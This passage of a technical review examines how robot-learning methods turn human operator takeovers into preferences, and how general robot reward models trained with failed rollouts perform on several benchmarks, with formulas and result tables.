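An operator who sees a robot arm carry a knife towards someone's hand will stop it, even if nobody has listed knife direction as a criterion. The operator judges the motion on the real machine as the mistake happens and then shows the robot what to do instead, whereas raters who compare recordings judge it afterwards from video. On this view, the decision to take over is the most useful judgement a person can give. It also takes little extra effort to collect, since a robot that learns by trial and error on real hardware often already has an operator beside it.

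### How a takeover becomes a preference

Suppose a robot is lowering a block towards the wrong slot and the operator steers it left. The training software records the state $s$ (what the cameras and joint sensors show), the operator's action $a^{\text{human}}$, and the action $a^{\text{robot}}$ the policy would have taken in the same state. Together they form a pairwise preference for $a^{\text{human}}$ over $a^{\text{robot}}$ in state $s$.

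Jain and colleagues treated a user's adjustment to a planned path as a comparison between the original path and the adjusted one. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) later trained a neural-network reward model to score people's demonstrations and corrections above slightly altered versions of the same motions. This method assumes only that the person's motion is better than similar motions. The training method for Physical Intelligence's π∗0.6 assumes more, because it labels every action in a correction as good.

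Even the weaker assumption involves a guess. The operator reacts to the motion so far and never sees the robot's next action, because the takeover prevents it. If the robot was about to recover by itself, the rejected action may have been fine.

### Taking credit away from the mistake

A rescued rollout can teach a robot to repeat the mistake that made the rescue necessary. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, designed a method called PACT to prevent this. The robot they train gets a reward only at the end, if the task succeeds. A network called the critic learns to predict the reward still to come after an action $a$ in state $s$, written $Q(s,a)$, by moving each prediction towards a target:

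$$\hat{y}_t = r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}), \qquad \gamma = 0.98,$$

where $a_{t+1}$ is the action the policy would take next. The policy then shifts towards actions with high predictions. Suppose the robot knocks a block askew, the operator straightens it, and the task succeeds 20 steps after the knock. Passed back through those steps, a final reward of 1 is worth $0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$ at the moment of the knock, so the critic comes to rate the knock highly.

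After a rollout in which the operator takes over, PACT first identifies the stretch that went wrong. It uses a progress model, which the team trains on 20 human demonstrations of the task before the robot starts practising. The model learns to predict how far through the task the robot is, on the assumption that progress in a demonstration rises evenly from 0 to 1. The bad segment starts where predicted progress falls by more than 0.045 within four steps. It ends when predicted progress begins to rise steadily again, or just before the takeover if it never does.

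The next step uses the preference pair from the first moment of the takeover. If the critic values the robot's action above the operator's, PACT treats the difference as the critic's error:

$$A = \max\big(Q(s, a^{\text{robot}}) - Q(s, a^{\text{human}}),\ 0\big).$$

The method subtracts a share of $A$ from the target of every step in the bad segment, where $A$ is the critic's value for the robot's action minus its value for the operator's. The share is 1 at the end of the segment and shrinks exponentially to $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$ at the start. If the critic assigns 0.70 to the robot's action and 0.55 to the operator's, $A$ is 0.15. The last step's target then drops by 0.15, the middle step's by about 0.03 and the first step's by less than 0.01. If the critic already assigns a higher value to the operator's action, the targets don't change.

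The pair also acts on the policy directly, through an extra term in its loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \lVert a - a^{\text{human}} \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{\lVert a - a^{\text{robot}} \rVert^2 + \epsilon}.$$

Here $a$ is the policy's average action in that state, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The first part pulls the policy towards the correction, and the second pushes it away from the rejected action. PACT uses the human judgement to update the critic and the policy directly, without training a separate reward model.

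### What PACT achieved on a real arm

Liu and colleagues tested PACT on five tasks with a six-jointed arm: pressing down a toaster handle, inserting a block into a shape-sorting board, picking a banana from a plate of food-shaped objects, moving an eggplant to a plate, and moving a part from one peg to another. They compared it only with HIL-SERL, a leading method that also trains on takeovers but treats every step of a rollout alike. In the table, "human control" is the share of the robot's steps during training that the operator performed.

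| Task | Success, HIL-SERL | Success, PACT | Human control, HIL-SERL | Human control, PACT | Minutes, HIL-SERL | Minutes, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 85% | 95% | 43.6% | 19.1% | 23.2 | 21.4 |
| Insertion | 73% | 90% | 45.3% | 32.5% | 51.8 | 30.3 |
| Pick | 67% | 95% | 35.8% | 26.1% | 75.0 | 46.6 |
| Pick and place | 55% | 70% | 54.9% | 36.6% | 110.8 | 94.5 |
| Assembly | 10% | 62.5% | 56.0% | 47.2% | 142.6 | 122.1 |
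| Average | 58% | 82.5% | 47.1% | 32.3% | 80.7 | 63.0 |

The reported 24.5% gain in success is in percentage points, and the 1.3 times faster convergence is the ratio of the average training times. Much of the gain in success comes from the assembly task, without which the average gain is 17.5 points. The paper doesn't report the number of evaluation trials, so it is hard to tell how much of any single difference is due to chance. But PACT did better on every task and every measure, which would be surprising if the method had no effect.

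On the insertion task, the team also removed each half of PACT in turn and measured success after 30 minutes. The full method reached 90%, compared with 60% without the correction to the critic and 80% without the extra policy term.

The evidence that PACT makes the critic more accurate is weaker. On the bad segments, HIL-SERL's critic overestimated the reward that followed by 0.02 to 0.11 on average, while PACT's critic underestimated it by 0.04 to 0.15. PACT's error was larger on four of the five tasks. This may not matter much, because that reward includes the operator's rescue, and a robot acting alone would presumably have earned less. Liu and colleagues describe the correction as a push in the right direction, not a precise value.

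For safety, the definition of a bad segment is a bigger concern. A robot that swings a knife past someone on its way to the plate is making steady progress, so there is no drop for the progress model to flag. The paper's settings include a fallback window of five steps, presumably for takeovers like this. The preference pair would still push the policy away from what it was doing when the operator took over.

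### Ringing a bell from above

In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the operator cares how the robot does the task. A robot arm has to press a bell, and it should approach from above because coming in from the side can knock the bell over. A reward for ringing the bell does not depend on the direction of approach. Robots trained without the operator's preferences tended to rush for contact and slide sideways close to the bell. When the arm strayed towards such a position during training, the operator moved it back.

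OHP-RL stores the same kind of pair as PACT but varies how much it counts. A small network called the gate outputs a weight $\beta(s)$ between 0 and 1 for each state, and the policy's extra loss is

$$\beta(s)\,\big(\lVert a - a^{\text{human}} \rVert - \lVert a - a^{\text{robot}} \rVert\big).$$

In states where the operator took over, training moves the gate towards $\sigma\big(Q(s,a^{\text{human}}) - Q(s,a^{\text{now}})\big)$, where $a^{\text{now}}$ is the action the latest policy would take. If the critic values the operator's action at 0.8 and the policy's at 0.2, the target weight is $\sigma(0.6) \approx 0.65$. Once the critic values both actions equally, the target weight is 0.5. In states from the robot's own practice, training moves the gate towards zero, so that the operator's preference does not spread to situations the operator never judged.

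Because the task reward is at most 1, the two values should rarely differ by much more than 1, which keeps the target weight between roughly 0.27 and 0.73. The gate therefore adjusts the operator's influence without removing it where a takeover happened.

The team tested OHP-RL against five other ways of using takeovers on a Franka arm. Besides the bell task, the robot had to push a ball and move a sandbag, which changes shape when gripped. These are the success rates without human help.

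| Method | Use of takeovers | Bell | Ball | Sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Imitates the corrections, with no task reward | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HIL-SERL | Adds them to the critic's training data | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SILRI | Also keeps the policy close to an imitation of them | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| HACO | Learns values from them, with no task reward | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| PVP (modified) | Passes the preference through the critic only | 100% | 32% | 34% |
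| OHP-RL | Gated preference on the policy | 100% | 70% | 68% |

Mo and colleagues do not state the number of trials either. Every success rate is an even percentage, which would fit 50 trials per task. If that is the number, OHP-RL beat SILRI on the sandbag by one trial. Its clear win was on the ball. Three methods reached 100% on the bell, so success rates can't show whether the preferences made the robot safer. The paper includes pictures of the arm's path with and without preferences, but it doesn't count sideways approaches or report contact forces.

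The preferences were also not enough by themselves. Without the task reward, OHP-RL rang the bell in only 34% of attempts. With a fixed weight of 0.5 instead of the gate, the success rate was 76%.

### What the seconds before a takeover reveal

PACT and OHP-RL build their preference pairs at the moment of takeover. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, also use the motion leading up to it. They assume that the operator's opinion of the motion declines as the takeover nears, so they rank each moment above the one after it. A separate set of pairs compares the corrected path, point by point, with the path the robot had planned. They fit a value function to each set using a model closely related to Bradley-Terry.

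The researchers tested this on 876 corrections from 120 people who had supervised an arm moving objects into place. Pairs from after the takeover were best for inferring where the person wanted the object to go. Pairs from before it were better for predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds compared with 1.2. Using both kinds of pairs gave good results on both tests, and worked about as well for people whose corrections were not in the training data. When the researchers shuffled the order of the values before a takeover, predictions got worse for five of the six models they tested, so the way the values decline seems to be informative.

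Wang and Fitzgerald haven't shown that the learned values produce a better robot, because they never used them to train one. They also fitted the value functions using the correct target positions, which a robot in a kitchen wouldn't have. But they take a correction to mean only that the new path is more acceptable than the old one, not that it is ideal, and I think that caution is right for this kind of data.

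### When the correction is clumsy

The assumption that the operator's action is better than the robot's is weakest for robots that are hard to control. In *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, operators used motion capture and a headset to control a humanoid with dexterous hands. Even skilled operators often began a takeover by hesitating, pulling the hand back or adjusting to the robot's pose. A policy trained to imitate the takeovers did worse on both test tasks than one trained only on the original demonstrations, and it often hesitated too.

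*ROVE* places the penalty for failure at the end of the period in which the operator adjusts to taking over, instead of at the start of the takeover, so the operator's fumbling counts as part of the failure. Over three rounds of practice, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% for wiping a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% for putting bread in a toaster.

PACT does the reverse and stores only the first step of each takeover as the preferred action. This is probably less risky on PACT's hardware, because Liu and colleagues' operators steered a single arm with a desktop controller, and the ROVE team accepts that takeovers on ordinary arms are often smooth. Still, Liu and colleagues did not check whether those first steps were good.

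Mo and colleagues tested imprecise corrections on the sandbag task by having operators move the arm only out of unsafe regions, not back towards a good path. SILRI, which imitates corrections, fell from 66% to 30%, while OHP-RL, which treats them as preferences, fell from 68% to 52%. Treating corrections as preferences therefore reduced the damage from imprecise ones but did not remove it.

### Late takeovers and needless ones

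Operators also react late. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) had people supervise simulated cars and found that the supervisors sometimes missed an error or waited to see whether the car would recover. If a driver brakes just before a tree, the car learns to avoid trees but not to stay on the road. To measure the effect of delay, the researchers trained a simulated humanoid on equal amounts of correction data, using a program in place of the human expert. Average reward was 4,165 with prompt takeovers and 3,343 with late ones.

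To correct for this, they ask the operator afterwards how late each takeover was, on a scale from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent a crash). They then treat a stretch of driving that led to a takeover as worse than an undisturbed stretch that the operator watched with the same tolerance or less. On a simulated motorway, cars trained this way crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 58% when the lateness labels were cruder and 85% for cars that only imitated the corrections. Nobody has yet shown the same benefit in robot manipulation.

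PACT partly addresses late takeovers, because its progress model can trace a problem back to before the operator stepped in. However, it puts the largest penalty on the last steps of the bad segment, so an early mistake like the badly angled grip in the espresso example would get little or none of the penalty.

Some takeovers are unnecessary, perhaps because the operator is impatient or misreads the robot's motion, but the software records the same preference pair either way. When the critic rates the robot's action above the operator's, PACT lowers the critic's estimates, on the assumption that the critic is wrong, while OHP-RL gives the operator's preference less weight. PACT's response is better if the takeover was justified; otherwise OHP-RL's is better.

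### Whether silence means approval

To measure how often people step in wrongly, or fail to step in, a researcher has to know what the robot would have done on its own. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore planned every motion in advance. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape in the matching hole. The robot was set to succeed in 75% of attempts for half the participants and in 25% for the other half.

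Wang and colleagues report that people failed to correct 2.8% of the competent robot's failures and 11.3% of the incompetent one's. The researchers had expected the opposite, thinking people would trust the competent robot and miss its errors. People also needlessly corrected 9.8% of the competent robot's sound motions, compared with 2.0% of the incompetent one's. The researchers suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

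These figures do not fit with another result in the same paper, the share of uncorrected motions that were failures. The incompetent robot had 48 planned failures and 16 planned successes per person. If people missed 11.3% of the failures, about 5 of the 21 uncorrected motions would be failures, or roughly 26%, but the paper reports 4.1%. For the competent robot, the same calculation gives 1%, but the paper reports 7.1%. Swapping the labels of the two groups gives about 4% and 9%, which is much closer to the reported figures, and would make the results match what the researchers expected. The direction of the effect is therefore uncertain. With either labelling, people made both kinds of error, and between 4% and 7% of the motions they left alone were failures.

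That error rate is fairly low, but the conditions were favourable. Participants believed their pay depended on the robot's success, and a red shape in a blue hole is easy to see. Wang and colleagues advise treating silence as weaker evidence of approval when the robot is competent, although this advice depends on the doubtful labels.

Assuming that an operator approves whenever they don't take over can fail badly when takeovers come late. Zhu and colleagues tested an earlier method that counts states well away from any takeover as good. On the motorway, its cars crashed or left the road in every run. On a simulated roundabout, the method did no worse than imitating the corrections, so how badly it does depends on the setting.

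PACT and OHP-RL avoid this assumption in their preference terms, which use only the states where an operator stepped in. But both also reward any rollout that ends in success, so they share the weakness of success labels. A rollout in which the plate lands hard still earns the full reward if the operator doesn't intervene. Operators who want gentle handling would have to take over for roughness as well as for failure, and do so consistently through hours of training.

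## The case for general reward models trained on failures

FPL and PACT each teach a robot one task. FPL's raters compared attempts at plating toast to improve toast-plating, and PACT's assembly task took about two hours of training with an operator standing by. A household robot would face thousands of tasks, and nobody is going to collect new judgements for each one. Many researchers therefore want a single reward model that takes a video of any robot and a written instruction, and returns a score. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) count 114 methods that use large pretrained networks to judge robot behaviour in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*.

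People who favour general models tend to concede that the current ones rate robots' behaviour too generously, and they blame the training data. Laboratories record demonstrations for robots to imitate, so they keep the good attempts and discard the rest. The data then shows thousands of plates reaching the table and hardly any breaking. Supporters propose training on bad behaviour too, including failures, clumsy successes and dangerous motions.

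### Measuring progress by the clock

Most general reward models start from a label that takes almost no effort to produce. Frame $t$ of a successful demonstration with $T$ frames gets a progress label of $t/T$. By this rule, a robot that takes 40 seconds to set a table is a quarter done after 10 seconds, even if it spent all 10 reaching for the first fork. Such errors are tolerable as long as the robot succeeds. The rule doesn't work for failed rollouts, because a robot that drops the plate at 30 seconds hasn't done three quarters of the job.

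Developers have found several ways to manufacture bad examples instead. ReWiND plays parts of successful videos backwards. Its loss, as Tian and colleagues write it, is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\left(r_t - \frac{t}{T}\right)^2 + \left(r_t^{-}\right)^2\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the predicted reward on the original video and $r_t^{-}$ the predicted reward on the altered one. Training pushes the first towards the clock and the second towards zero. RoboReward, which grades a whole rollout from 1 to 5, learns from successful videos that its developers cut short or paired with an instruction for a different task. It also trains on some real rollouts from RoboArena.

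Robo-Dopamine compares two moments of a rollout and outputs a signed number for how far the robot has moved towards the goal or away from it. It needs a picture of the finished task as well as the instruction. GVL involves no reward training. It prompts a general vision-language model to estimate how complete the task is in each frame, with the frames given in random order. Shuffling matters because a model that receives the frames in order can do well by answering with steadily rising numbers.

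*Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a reward model trained only on timing, without any failures, can still help. The team took 11 evenly spaced frames from each successful or demonstration video in 24 datasets and trained a vision-language model to predict each frame's position in time. The trained model predicted the right tenth in 13.9% of cases, up from 13.1% before training, and came within two tenths in 50.6%, up from 42.0%. These gains were modest, but when the team used the rewards to weight the data for imitation on physical robots, the policies improved on all four tasks.

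The usual test of these models has the same limitation as the labels. Value-order correlation measures how closely the scores on a successful video rise with time, so a model that only tracked elapsed time would get a perfect 1. The test can't show whether a reward model would lower its score for a broken plate, because the test videos contain none.

### Where the scores and the evaluators disagree

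Tian and colleagues tested three of these models against people's judgements instead. They used 723 tasks from RoboArena, each with two to six rollouts that an evaluator had scored from 0 to 100. The models were ReWiND, trained on a large pool of expert demonstrations; GVL, running on GPT-5; and the eight-billion-parameter version of Robo-Dopamine. Each model's score for a rollout was the sum of its rewards over time.

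Their measure, preference ordering accuracy, pools the pairwise agreement between model and evaluator over all tasks. For a task $c$, let $P_c$ be the set of rollout pairs to which the evaluator gave different scores, and let $D_c$ be the share of those pairs that the reward model puts in the opposite order. Then

$$A = 1 - \frac{\sum_c |P_c|\, D_c}{\sum_c |P_c|}.$$

Suppose the model gets the only pair wrong on one task and two of ten pairs wrong on another. Then $A = 1 - (1 \times 1 + 10 \times 0.2)/11 \approx 0.73$. A task with six rollouts can contribute 15 pairs, so it counts up to 15 times as much as a task with two rollouts.

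The three models scored between 0.72 and 0.77 on the 427 pick-and-place tasks. They scored in the low to mid 0.6s on pouring and on turning objects to a new position, and between 0.52 and 0.62 on the 47 tasks that involved using a tool, such as wiping a whiteboard. Guessing would score about 0.5.

Two videos suggest why. In one, which the team recorded on its own hardware, a robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models' rewards kept rising through the collision. In the other, a robot pouring nuts onto a plate spilled some over the edge, while the rewards from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. In both videos the robot was visibly making progress on the task, and such progress had accompanied success in the training data.

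Preference ordering accuracy can't show whether the models are over-generous, because it depends only on which rollout gets the higher score. A model that scored everything too low could get the same result. The evidence that the models give false positives comes from the few videos. The drop in accuracy on harder tasks could also come partly from disagreement between evaluators. One evaluator scored each set of rollouts, and people may agree less about how well a robot wiped a board than about whether it picked up a cup. Without a measure of how often two evaluators agree, we can't tell how far 0.62 is from the best achievable score. Adding up rewards over time also favours longer rollouts, unless every rollout contributes the same number of frames.

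Still, the middle step of the argument holds up. The three models come from different families, but all get worse on the same kinds of task, where how the robot does the job matters most.

### Showing the model what bad looks like

The team tested whether bad examples help by adding three kinds of evidence in turn to GVL's prompt. The standard prompt already instructs the model to consider unsafe behaviour and allows a reward of zero for clear safety violations.

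They first used a language model to condense the RoboArena evaluators' written comments on each task into a short list of typical failures, such as grasping the right object but failing to let go. These text descriptions barely changed the accuracy. A written description of a failure, such as an unstable placement, evidently isn't enough for a vision-language model to recognise it in a picture.

Adding frames from real failures to the descriptions improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as pick-and-place and pushing. Failures on these tasks are easy to see because the robot grabs the wrong object or misses it. The frames did not help on tool use.

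The last addition was a penalty label for every moment of a failed rollout. RoboArena has no such labels, so the team generated them with GVL. They ran it ten times on a pair of rollouts, with some randomness in its answers, and kept a set of rewards that ranked the two as the human evaluator had. They then put the worse rollout's rewards into the prompt as an example of how to score bad behaviour. This raised accuracy by about 10%, even on pouring and tool use. When the robot dropped a whiteboard wiper in one video, only the version with penalty labels cut the reward sharply.

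The pattern fits the argument that human-checked examples of bad behaviour carry information that instructions don't. However, all of this evidence comes from prompting one model without retraining it. The "penalty labels" are GVL's own predictions, filtered using human preferences only at the level of the whole rollout. The failure descriptions came from evaluators' comments on the same tasks used in the test. The team removed the rollout that supplied Robo-Dopamine's goal image from the test, but the paper describes no such step for the failure examples. Some of the improvement may therefore come from information about the rollouts that the model later scored. A fairer test would use failures from one set of tasks and measure accuracy on another.

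GVL is also limited by its prompt, which presents the frames in random order and asks for a separate judgement of each. A collision happens between frames, and if the bowl ends up roughly where it started, no single frame shows that anything happened.

### Training on failed rollouts at scale

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents Robometer, a reward model trained on failed attempts as well as demonstrations. Failed attempts have no sensible progress labels, because nobody knows how complete one was at, say, second 12. But a failed attempt was surely worse than a successful attempt at the same task. The model therefore learns progress from demonstrations and learns from failures by comparing attempts.

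Robometer builds on Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with four billion parameters. During training it receives an instruction and two videos, each cut down to eight frames so that length gives nothing away about quality. Its loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}}.$$

The progress term applies to each frame of the first video. The target is $t/T$ again, but the network outputs a probability for each of ten bins between 0 and 1 instead of a single number. A target halfway between two bin centres becomes a 50% probability on each, and the loss is the cross-entropy between target and prediction. In use, the model's progress score is the average of the bin centres weighted by their predicted probabilities.

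For the preference term, the network computes a single number $z$ from both videos together. The loss is $-\log \sigma(z)$ if the first video is better and $-\log(1 - \sigma(z))$ if the second is better. This resembles the Bradley-Terry loss, with $z$ in place of the difference between two rewards. In Bradley-Terry training, a preference directly moves the rewards of the two rollouts apart. In Robometer, $z$ and the progress scores come from separate outputs of one network, so a preference affects the progress scores only through the parts of the network that both outputs share, and the two outputs can disagree.

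The success term trains a third output to be 1 on the last frame of a demonstration and 0 on all earlier frames. Robots can use this output to decide when an attempt is over.

The pairs for the preference term come from three sources:

- An expert demonstration against a failure at the same task, or two rollouts with different recorded scores.
- Two videos of different tasks, where the better one is whichever matches the instruction. The other gets a progress target of zero throughout.
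- A stretch of a demonstration against the same stretch with some or all of it played backwards.

Robometer derives its preferences between these videos from existing records rather than new comparisons by raters. Most of these records show whether the robot succeeded, but for RoboArena, evaluators' scores determine which rollout is better.

The training set has 1,059,370 recordings from 21 robot platforms, plus videos of people. The total is somewhat inflated because it counts some rollouts once per camera, and because the team split 34,098 recordings from one humanoid-style robot into 216,911 subtask recordings. The datasets that mix good and bad attempts contribute about 140,000 recordings, or 13%. Of these, some 102,000 are simulated, and one simulated set consists of demonstrations replayed with random noise in the actions. Although the project was designed around failures, only about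 38,000 recordings of physical robots, under 4% of the total, come from datasets assembled to include failures.

### What the failures added

The team tested Robometer on rollouts it had collected at three universities, in scenes that none of the models had trained on. The main measure, Kendall's τ, takes pairs of failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task and subtracts the share ordered incorrectly from the share ordered correctly. Robometer scored 0.64, and the best rival, a version of RoboReward, scored 0.50. If there are no ties, those scores correspond to ordering 82% and 75% of pairs correctly. Robometer still scored 0.55 when trained only on RoboReward's data, so the method accounts for some of the gain and the larger dataset accounts for more.

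The team also removed parts of the training one at a time. In the table, "gap" is the average difference in final reward between successful and failed rollouts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated results come from separate training runs on a much smaller dataset of about 1,700 demonstrations. The third row adds about 1,900 generated failures.

| Training | Rises with time (new scenes) | Kendall's τ (new scenes) | Gap (new scenes) | Kendall's τ (simulated) | Gap (simulated) |
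|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Plus comparisons, no failed rollouts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Plus failed rollouts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| As above, but a small network without pretraining | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.14 | −0.02 |

Value-order correlation, in the first column of results, hardly changes across the top three rows, while the ranking score doubles. This is strong evidence that the correlation is a poor measure of how well a reward model tells good rollouts from bad ones. A model trained on progress alone had a correlation with time of 0.93, but it gave successful rollouts a final reward only 0.08 higher than failed ones.

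The second and third rows give less support to the view that real failures are what reward models have lacked, because much of the improvement came from artificial bad examples. In new scenes, the comparisons improved the ranking by 0.23 when the only bad examples were reversed videos and mismatched instructions. Adding failed rollouts improved it by another 0.10. In simulation, the failed rollouts mattered more: the comparisons added 0.11 and the failures added 0.18.

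The physical experiments are more informative about the claim that one model can serve many robots. The team used Robometer, without further training, as the reward for improving a VLA on a Franka arm. A person only had to reset the scene, because the reward model determined when each attempt was over. On a single-stage task, success rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, compared with 55% with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, it rose from 20% to 70%, while training with RoboReward brought no improvement. Each of these success rates comes from 20 trials. The reported 2.5-fold advantage seems to be the average of the two tasks' ratios; the average success rates, 77.5% and 37.5%, differ by a factor of about 2.1.

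RoboReward often gave full marks when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and rewarded the mistake. Training on mismatched instructions should prevent this sort of error. But RoboReward's five grades are also much coarser than Robometer's continuous score, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of bad examples. In a smaller simulation experiment that does isolate it, policies learned faster on two tasks with the full Robometer recipe than with the versions that lacked failures or comparisons.

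Robometer also adapts well. After further training on about 11,000 rollouts from a dataset of robot failures, it reached a Kendall's τ of 0.80 on that dataset. Plain Qwen3-VL scored 0.10 after the same training, below the 0.44 that Robometer scored before any adaptation. A laboratory with a new robot and a modest set of its own failures could benefit from starting with a general model.

Robometer did less well at detecting failures during a rollout. The test used 100 rollouts across seven tasks, and 70 of the rollouts were failures. Robometer's average F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward. On towel folding it scored 0.58, no better than a method that relies on the policy's own uncertainty. The scores are also hard to interpret because the team presumably didn't compute F1 in the usual way. A detector that called every rollout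 a failure would normally get 0.82 on such data, but VLAC, an earlier reward model that the team says flags failures too readily, got 0.16.

Robometer learns from failures mainly that success is better than failure. Tian and colleagues ask for more, because their "bad behaviour" includes rollouts that complete the task in a way people would reject. Every expert demonstration in Robometer's training data ends with a progress target of 1, even if a knife came close to a person. A dangerous success is therefore usually the preferred recording in its pair. The RoboArena scores could correct this where evaluators deducted marks for roughness, but they cover about 1% of the recordings. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train the model to predict safety-critical states, and suggest adding a separate safety output if someone provides the labels.

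### Letting a model state the preferences

Robometer takes its comparisons from existing records, whereas *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, July 2026) gets them from a vision-language model. The model receives two short videos, a description of the task, and pictures of the start and the goal. It outputs which video is better, or that it can't compare them.

CoRe uses these answers twice. A language model writes candidate reward functions as code, four at a time over five rounds, and CoRe keeps the one that agrees with the most preferences. A neural network then learns a second reward from the same preferences, to cover what the code leaves out, and the robot trains on the sum of the two. The researchers select code by preference because, in a simulated hammering task, selecting by task completion favoured reward functions based only on the nail, and the robot drove the nail in with the handle of the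 hammer.

On seven simulated tasks, policies trained this way succeeded in 99.0% of attempts on average, compared with 99.3% for the benchmark's hand-written reward and 75.5% for Eureka, which has a language model write the reward code. On a physical UR5 arm, with 20 attempts per task, policies opened a drawer in 90% of attempts, hammered a nail in 80% and turned a dial in 70%. Each simulated task needed between 150 and 500 preferences, and the average training run cost 37 cents in language model fees, less than human raters would cost.

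The preferences were fairly poor. The model picked the better video in 51.5% of pairs, picked the worse one in 15.0%, and made no choice in 33.5%. When it chose, it was correct about 77% of the time. The same calculation gives 73% for single images. The method seems to tolerate this much noise, at least on tasks where the code-based reward already contributes a lot.

"Better" here means closer to completing the task, so the test doesn't show whether the model's judgements match people's views on how a robot should move. The learned part of the reward couldn't reflect such views about the arm, because the researchers made the simulated arm invisible in the training pictures to help the image-based methods focus on the objects. An arm that swept past someone's face on its way to the drawer would look the same as one that kept its distance. Tian and colleagues' results for GVL on tool use suggest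 that a vision-language model's answers would need a lot of checking if it were asked directly about the way a robot moved.

### Whether anyone can collect enough bad behaviour

The obvious objection to training on failures is that robot failures are expensive and sometimes dangerous. A chatbot can produce a million bad answers overnight without hurting anyone, and raters can read them straight away. A robot has to make its mistakes in real time, on hardware that breaks, and somebody has to reset the scene after each one. Some failures, such as a knife hitting a hand, are too dangerous to record in large numbers. RoboArena spreads the work over several sites, but it still depends on people to match the starting positions and keep the robot from doing damage.

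Tian and colleagues reply that most of the data already exists. Robots fail constantly during debugging and routine operation, but laboratories and companies delete the recordings or keep them private. The researchers mainly want people to stop discarding these recordings and to agree on common formats and labels so that others can use them. They would prioritize rollouts that look like progress but people reject, because current models are most likely to misjudge those.

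Using routine logs answers the objection about cost better than the one about danger, because the logs will contain many dropped cups and misplaced forks but very few injuries. An operator supervising the robot will usually step in before the worst happens. If they see a knife heading for someone's hand, they take over, and the log records a near miss followed by a rescue. The takeover could still serve as a label, since it marks roughly when a person judged that things were going wrong.

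For rarer events, Tian and colleagues propose synthetic failures, from physics simulators or from video models that predict what would happen if the robot acted differently. They would use these to supplement real failures, which would show where the simulators are wrong. Liang, Lin and colleagues give reasons to be cautious about the artificial examples used so far. A reversed video teaches the model that undoing progress is bad, but a real failure, such as dropping a cup, doesn't look like a success played backwards. Pairing a video with an instruction for a different task teaches the model to tell tasks apart, but doesn't prepare it for a robot that puts a cup on the wrong shelf. With simulated failures, the model may learn to recognise the simulator's quirks instead of the failure.

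Reversal has a further weakness for safety. The lid that hit the bowl kept moving towards the table, so the harm was a side effect of steady progress. Rewinding can't produce that kind of failure.

Tian and colleagues argue that nobody can calibrate a reward model's false-positive rate using successes alone. This is their answer to researchers who would rather have the model estimate its own uncertainty than train it on more failures. Others object that the pretraining data behind these systems already includes many accidents from internet footage. Tian and colleagues agree, but argue that a reward model needs examples of robots' behaviour paired with people's judgements of it, which this footage lacks. Missing force and touch signals may also explain some of the errors.

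### A harder test and newer models

Since the position paper appeared, other researchers have begun to fill the gap. *Event2Reward* (October 2026) trains on most of a collection of 73,084 annotated recordings, with separate categories for normal successes, suboptimal successes and failures. A yes-or-no success label would group the first two together. *FIERCE* (2026) trains an estimate of progress together with one of the risk that a proposed action will lead to failure. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses Robometer to decide when a robot should ask a person for help, so operators would not have to watch as constantly as they do with takeover methods. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests whether a model's reward for a rollout changes when someone rewords the instruction.

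The broadest independent check so far is RRM-Bench-1K, which Liang, Lin and colleagues published in November 2026 along with their survey. Its 1,117 videos show five robots attempting 52 tasks under learned policies, so the failures are ones the policies really made. Annotators went through each video frame by frame and marked when a task condition became true and when it stopped being true. If a robot puts the books on a shelf and then knocks the shelf over, the reference score rises and then falls.

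The team tested how well 27 reward models and general vision-language models could detect, second by second, whether the task had moved forwards or backwards. The table gives a selection. The middle column shows the share of real setbacks that each model detected, and the last shows the share of its reported setbacks that were real.

| Model | Setbacks caught | Reports of setbacks that were right |
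|---|---|---|
| RoboReward (4 billion parameters) | 4% | 21% |
| Robometer | 26% | 18% |
| VLAC-Cut | 27% | 28% |
| GVL, running on Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42% | 17% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 (4 billion parameters) | 52% | 16% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, comparing two frames | 36% | 33% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the frames in order | 24% | 74% |

None of the models tracks setbacks reliably. The ones that catch more of them mostly do so by raising many false alarms. The published figures imply that about 90% of the changes in the test are steps forward, so a program that always answered "forwards" would be right more often than any model in the study.

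The models were much better at judging whole rollouts. Complete successes were about twice as common in the tenth of rollouts with the highest final Robometer scores as in a random selection. RoboReward did equally well, although it misses nearly every setback along the way. These models are fairly reliable for sorting recordings afterwards, but much less so for giving a robot moment-by-moment feedback.

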